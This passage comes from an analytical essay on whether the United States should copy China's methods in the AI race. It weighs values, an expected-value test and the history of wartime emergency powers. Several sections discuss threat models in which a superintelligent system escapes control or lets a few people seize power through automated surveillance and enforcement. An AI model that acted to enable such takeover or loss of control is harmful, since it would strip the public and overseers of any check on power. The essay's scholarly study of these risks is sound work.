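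This model also gives the most support to copying China, since it makes speed the only thing that matters. But a dominant country spreads the values it has when it wins, so if it adopted mass surveillance during the race, it may spread that too.

In the second model, encoded values, people build their principles into a technology. Roman engineers, for example, sent water to public fountains first, then to the baths, then to private houses. China requires its chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". Drexel finds the American effort half-hearted, and he wants a presidential council or a congressional commission to work out what democratic AI should be for. Kennan had likewise told Washington to offer other nations a "much more positive and constructive picture" of the world it wanted, because many cared more about security than about abstract freedom.

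Drexel's own example shows how weak the values encoded in a technology can be. American engineers designed the internet to resist central control, but China, with help from American companies, turned it into a tool of censorship and surveillance. He concludes that "technology neither establishes nor preserves values passively". This also makes cheap Chinese models look somewhat less threatening, because a foreign company can retrain an open-weight model or use it for tasks that don't involve politics, such as sorting invoices.

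In the third model, emergent control regimes, rivals gradually agree on rules because each has something to gain. President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech helped lead to the International Atomic Energy Agency. It also made the United States look responsible and drew the Soviet Union into an expensive competition to build reactors abroad. Drexel thinks Washington is better placed than Beijing to lead such efforts on AI, partly because it has many allies and no reputation for techno-authoritarianism. Copying China's surveillance would damage the United States' reputation and make its allies harder to persuade.

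### A victory that ends liberal government

Winning the race could itself endanger American democracy. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from a common assumption among supporters of a race, that the first country with superintelligence will be able to overpower every other. They point out that whoever controlled such a system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the national security establishment, could also overpower everyone else at home. A coup would be much more likely to succeed, and liberal democracy would depend on the goodwill of a few people. Racing increases the danger because the project has to be fast and secret, which leaves little room for public oversight.

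A government might still decide to build superintelligence. In a hypothetical example, American officials see a 10% chance of losing control of their own system and a 20% chance that China will build one if they do not, which they consider just as bad as losing control. Going ahead therefore looks like the smaller risk.

The example leaves out the danger at home. Suppose that even if the officials kept control of the system, there was a one-in-nine chance that it would end liberal government, which they considered equally bad. The total risk of going ahead would then be 10% plus one-ninth of the remaining 90%, or 20%. If the chance were higher than one in nine, holding back would be safer.

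Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma. In their illustration, two states get 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Racing is the best response to a rival that races, but a state that trusts its rival to hold back does much better by holding back too. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is the best response whatever the rival does. Agreement is possible if each side can check on the other. Katzke and Futerman think this is feasible because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. That is doubtful because laboratories use much the same chips and staff for their commercial models as for their most ambitious research.

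Their warning about concentrated power is convincing if superintelligence would be decisive. If AI advances more gradually, both the danger and the reason to race are smaller. The American nuclear monopoly didn't end democracy at home, but atomic bombs can't be used to read citizens' messages or arrest people. The warning applies to private laboratories as well as to state control, but state control would put the most powerful AI under the same executive that already commands the army and the federal police.

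### A test for imitation

Whether imitating China is worthwhile depends on how much it raises the chance of winning and how much it lowers the value of winning. Let *V* be the value of winning with American institutions intact, *v* the value of winning after imitating China, and *L* the value of losing. Let *p0* be the chance of winning without imitation and *p1* the chance with it.

1. Without imitation, the expected value is *p0V* + (1 − *p0*)*L*, which is the same as *L* + *p0*(*V* − *L*).
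2. With imitation, it is *L* + *p1*(*v* − *L*).
3. Matching therefore pays only if *p1*(*v* − *L*) is greater than *p0*(*V* − *L*).
4. Rearranged, *v* must be greater than *L* + (*p0*/*p1*)(*V* − *L*).

On a scale where *V* is 100 and an outcome that is neither good nor bad is 0, the table shows how high *v* must be for imitation to be worthwhile.

| Chance of winning, without and with imitation | Losing is tolerable (*L* = 50) | Losing is worth nothing (*L* = 0) | Losing is as bad as winning is good (*L* = −100) |
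|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.75 | Above 96.7 | Above 93.3 | Above 86.7 |
| 0.30 and 0.60 | Above 75 | Above 50 | Above 0 |

If the United States is already likely to win and imitating China would add only five percentage points to its chances, then with *L* at 0, imitation is worthwhile only if it gives up less than 6.7 of the 100 points that victory is worth. If the country is likely to lose and imitation would double its chances, imitation is worthwhile even if it gives up almost half the value of victory. So people with the same values can disagree about copying China because they disagree about who is winning.

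The numbers are only illustrations. For the test to work properly, *p0* should be the chance of winning with the best measures that don't imitate China, such as export controls, faster permits and cooperation with allies. Comparing imitation with doing nothing would exaggerate how much imitation adds to the chance of winning.

Imitation might also reduce the chance of winning. Third Way's *Competing Values Will Shape US-China AI Race*, a report written during the Biden administration, calls a predictable legal system "one of the great unsung assets" of the United States. It contrasts this with the Chinese crackdown that began in 2020, which it says wiped $1.1 trillion from the country's big technology companies. If adopting Chinese methods scared off investors in the same way, *p1* would be lower than *p0*. Imitation would then be worthwhile only if it made victory more valuable (*v* higher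 than *V*), which few of its supporters claim.

Each proposed measure needs its own *v*. Faster permits for power lines would leave American freedoms almost untouched, so even a small improvement in the odds could justify them. Reading citizens' messages would have to improve the odds a great deal to be justified.

### Would defeat end the values anyway?

The strongest reply from people who would copy China is that defeat would destroy American values too. Keeping its privacy laws would do a country little good if it then had to obey Beijing. Amodei takes this danger as seriously as they do. He writes that if one country's military had a vastly superior AI, fighting it would be like a war between humans and mice, and the result could be a global totalitarian dictatorship.

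This reply has some weight under the test. When *L* falls from 0 to −100, the sacrifice that a five-point gain can justify doubles from 6.7 points to 13.3, which is still small. A five-point gain would justify giving up half the value of victory only if *L* were below −650, meaning that defeat would be more than six and a half times as bad as an intact victory is good. Some people believe permanent tyranny would be that bad, but they also have to show that an America that had adopted Beijing's methods would still be much better than what they fear from Beijing.

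Sceptics think a Chinese lead might be less terrible than Americans assume. China could have better models without ruling the world, since the United States could keep its nuclear weapons, its allies and its own AI. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper that strongly favours an American lead, also says the competition has no finish line after which one side has conclusively won.

Sceptics also argue that the Communist Party's determination to stay in power might make it more careful with AI. An AI system that nobody could control would threaten the Party's rule, and Beijing is more willing than Washington to stop a private company. On this view, someone who mainly fears uncontrolled AI has less reason to want China to lose. Sceptics add that an American superintelligence would serve whoever governed the United States at the time, and that person might not be committed to democracy.

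The argument from nuclear deterrence is stronger than the argument from the Party's caution. Amodei doubts that nuclear weapons would deter a country with much better AI, because it might find the submarines that carry them or disable the satellites that warn of an attack. That is possible, but nobody has shown that it is likely. The Party's caution is harder to rely on because officials in authoritarian states often hide bad news, as Moscow did after the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak. Even if Beijing kept perfect control of its AI, it could use that AI to oppress people.

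The Chinese state already does this in Xinjiang, where Anthropic says security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications to control ethnic minorities. Third Way cites a 2022 survey in which 91% of people in China said they trusted their government, but people who risk punishment for criticism have reason to give a safe answer. So *L* is probably well below *V* for anyone who values political freedom, though it may be far higher than it would be if China conquered the world. The smaller the gap between *L* and *V*, the less value imitation can sacrifice and still be worthwhile.

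### Do emergency powers end?

Defenders of imitating China can also argue that it would be temporary. The United States has suspended many freedoms in wartime and later restored them. During the First World War the government took over the railways, shipping, telephones and telegraphs, fixed the prices of dozens of goods and conscripted nearly three million men. Most of these controls ended soon after the fighting stopped. If controls on AI also ended, they might do little long-term harm.

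Higgs and Twight (1987), in *National Emergency and the Erosion of Private Property Rights*, use the same history to argue that emergencies work like a ratchet, with government keeping some of the power it gains. They concede that the government restored most private rights after 1918, but note that taxes stayed higher and that a 1920 law kept the railways under close federal control. Many business and political leaders had also learned that Washington could run an economy, and they used that lesson in the Depression.

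The two economists explain why governments keep some emergency powers:

1. Officials learn to run the controls better and to placate people who complain.
2. Partial controls don't lead straight to tyranny, so people stop believing those who warn that they will.
3. Some people build successful careers within the new system and come to support it.

The Second World War had more lasting effects, including a 1948 law that imposed conscription in peacetime. One congressman admitted that this was contrary to American tradition but said, "We are not living in an ordinary time."

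Posner and Vermeule (2003), in *Accommodating Emergencies*, make the main case against the ratchet theory, which holds that executive power grows in emergencies and doesn't shrink back afterward. They argue that the theory doesn't identify a mechanism that would let power rise but keep it from falling. They also object to its assumption that lasting change is bad, because fear is often the right response to a threat and the old arrangements are sometimes worth replacing.

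Both sides have a point. Higgs and Twight offer a mechanism that explains why powers might persist, but not why they could never shrink. The peacetime draft, for example, ended in 1973. Higgs and Twight also count the minimum wage and Social Security as losses of freedom, though many Americans would call them gains. But a temporary power can do permanent harm. The government eventually released the roughly 110,000 people of Japanese descent it imprisoned during World War II, but it could not give them back the years they lost.

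Legal emergencies can outlast their causes by decades. Little writes on History.com that a Senate committee set up in 1973 found four national emergencies still in force, including one that President Roosevelt had declared over the banks in 1933. Congress ended all four in 1976 and passed new rules for future emergencies. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists the emergency President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 as still in effect in June 2026. That emergency mostly restricts dealings with a foreign government, so its age alone doesn't prove that it has harmed American democracy.

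International evidence is more worrying. *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019) studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. A later version, *Autocratization by Decree*, raises the figure to 75%. These are relative increases, so if a democracy had a 4% chance of eroding in a given year, a 75% increase would raise it to 7%. It is also uncertain whether emergencies cause the erosion, because governments declare them when their countries are already in trouble. The 2019 paper compares an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse.

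Governments usually stay within constitutional limits when they declare emergencies. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* found that 115 of 853 declarations, or about 13%, were unlawful. Autocracies broke their own rules more often than democracies did. But a lawful emergency can still do damage. The Supreme Court did not stop the wartime imprisonment of Japanese Americans.

The test shows how confident a government needs to be that its measures will end before imitation is justified. Suppose *v* is 100 if the country later reverses the measures, because they do no lasting harm, and 50 if they become permanent. If losing is worth nothing, raising the chance of winning from 0.70 to 0.75 justifies imitation only when the chance of reversal is above 87%. If losing is as bad as winning is good, the chance of reversal must still be above 73%. The American record of lifting wartime controls is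 encouraging, but the legacies that Higgs and Twight describe make that much confidence hard to justify for a broad programme.

AI competition also has no obvious end. The two world wars ended on known dates, after which people could demand their freedoms back. If Anthropic is right that the contest with China has no finish line, officials could always say it was too early to restore those freedoms.

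### When rulers need fewer people

AI could also make emergency powers harder to reverse than in the past. Governments have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that even dictators currently rely on others, and warns that AI could make both coups and lasting dictatorships easier. Amodei makes the same point about repression, which is limited today because the people who carry it out are often unwilling to be completely inhumane. An automated police force would not have that limit unless its designers built it in.

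This makes the history of wartime controls less reassuring. Washington gave up its powers when voters, judges, business owners and soldiers could make them difficult to keep. Friedberg credits Americans' suspicion of state power with restraining the government in the Cold War, but that restraint also depended on people who could refuse to cooperate. If AI did most of the surveillance and enforcement, the same public attitudes might have much less effect.

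But a government that relies on AI still needs people to build, supply and maintain the systems. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) argues that AI increases what a state can do while making its leaders dependent on these systems and the companies behind them. A ruler might need only a few hundred engineers instead of a hundred thousand police officers. The engineers could act as a check by refusing to help, as Anthropic did when it would not drop its limits. They could also become a danger, because they might determine which choices were possible while elected officials went on signing the orders.

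States have traditionally protected themselves against coups by dividing their armed forces so that no commander controls all of them. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* finds that dividing control of AI in the same way helps only if no single group can disable every means of recovery. Having several laboratories would therefore offer little protection if they all depended on one cloud company, or if one official could give orders to them all.

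Measures that concentrate control over AI are the riskiest to adopt temporarily. Congress can close an investment fund or restore a safety rule even if the president objects, as long as elections and courts still work. It would have much more trouble taking back a surveillance system or an automated army from a president who could use it against anyone who tried.
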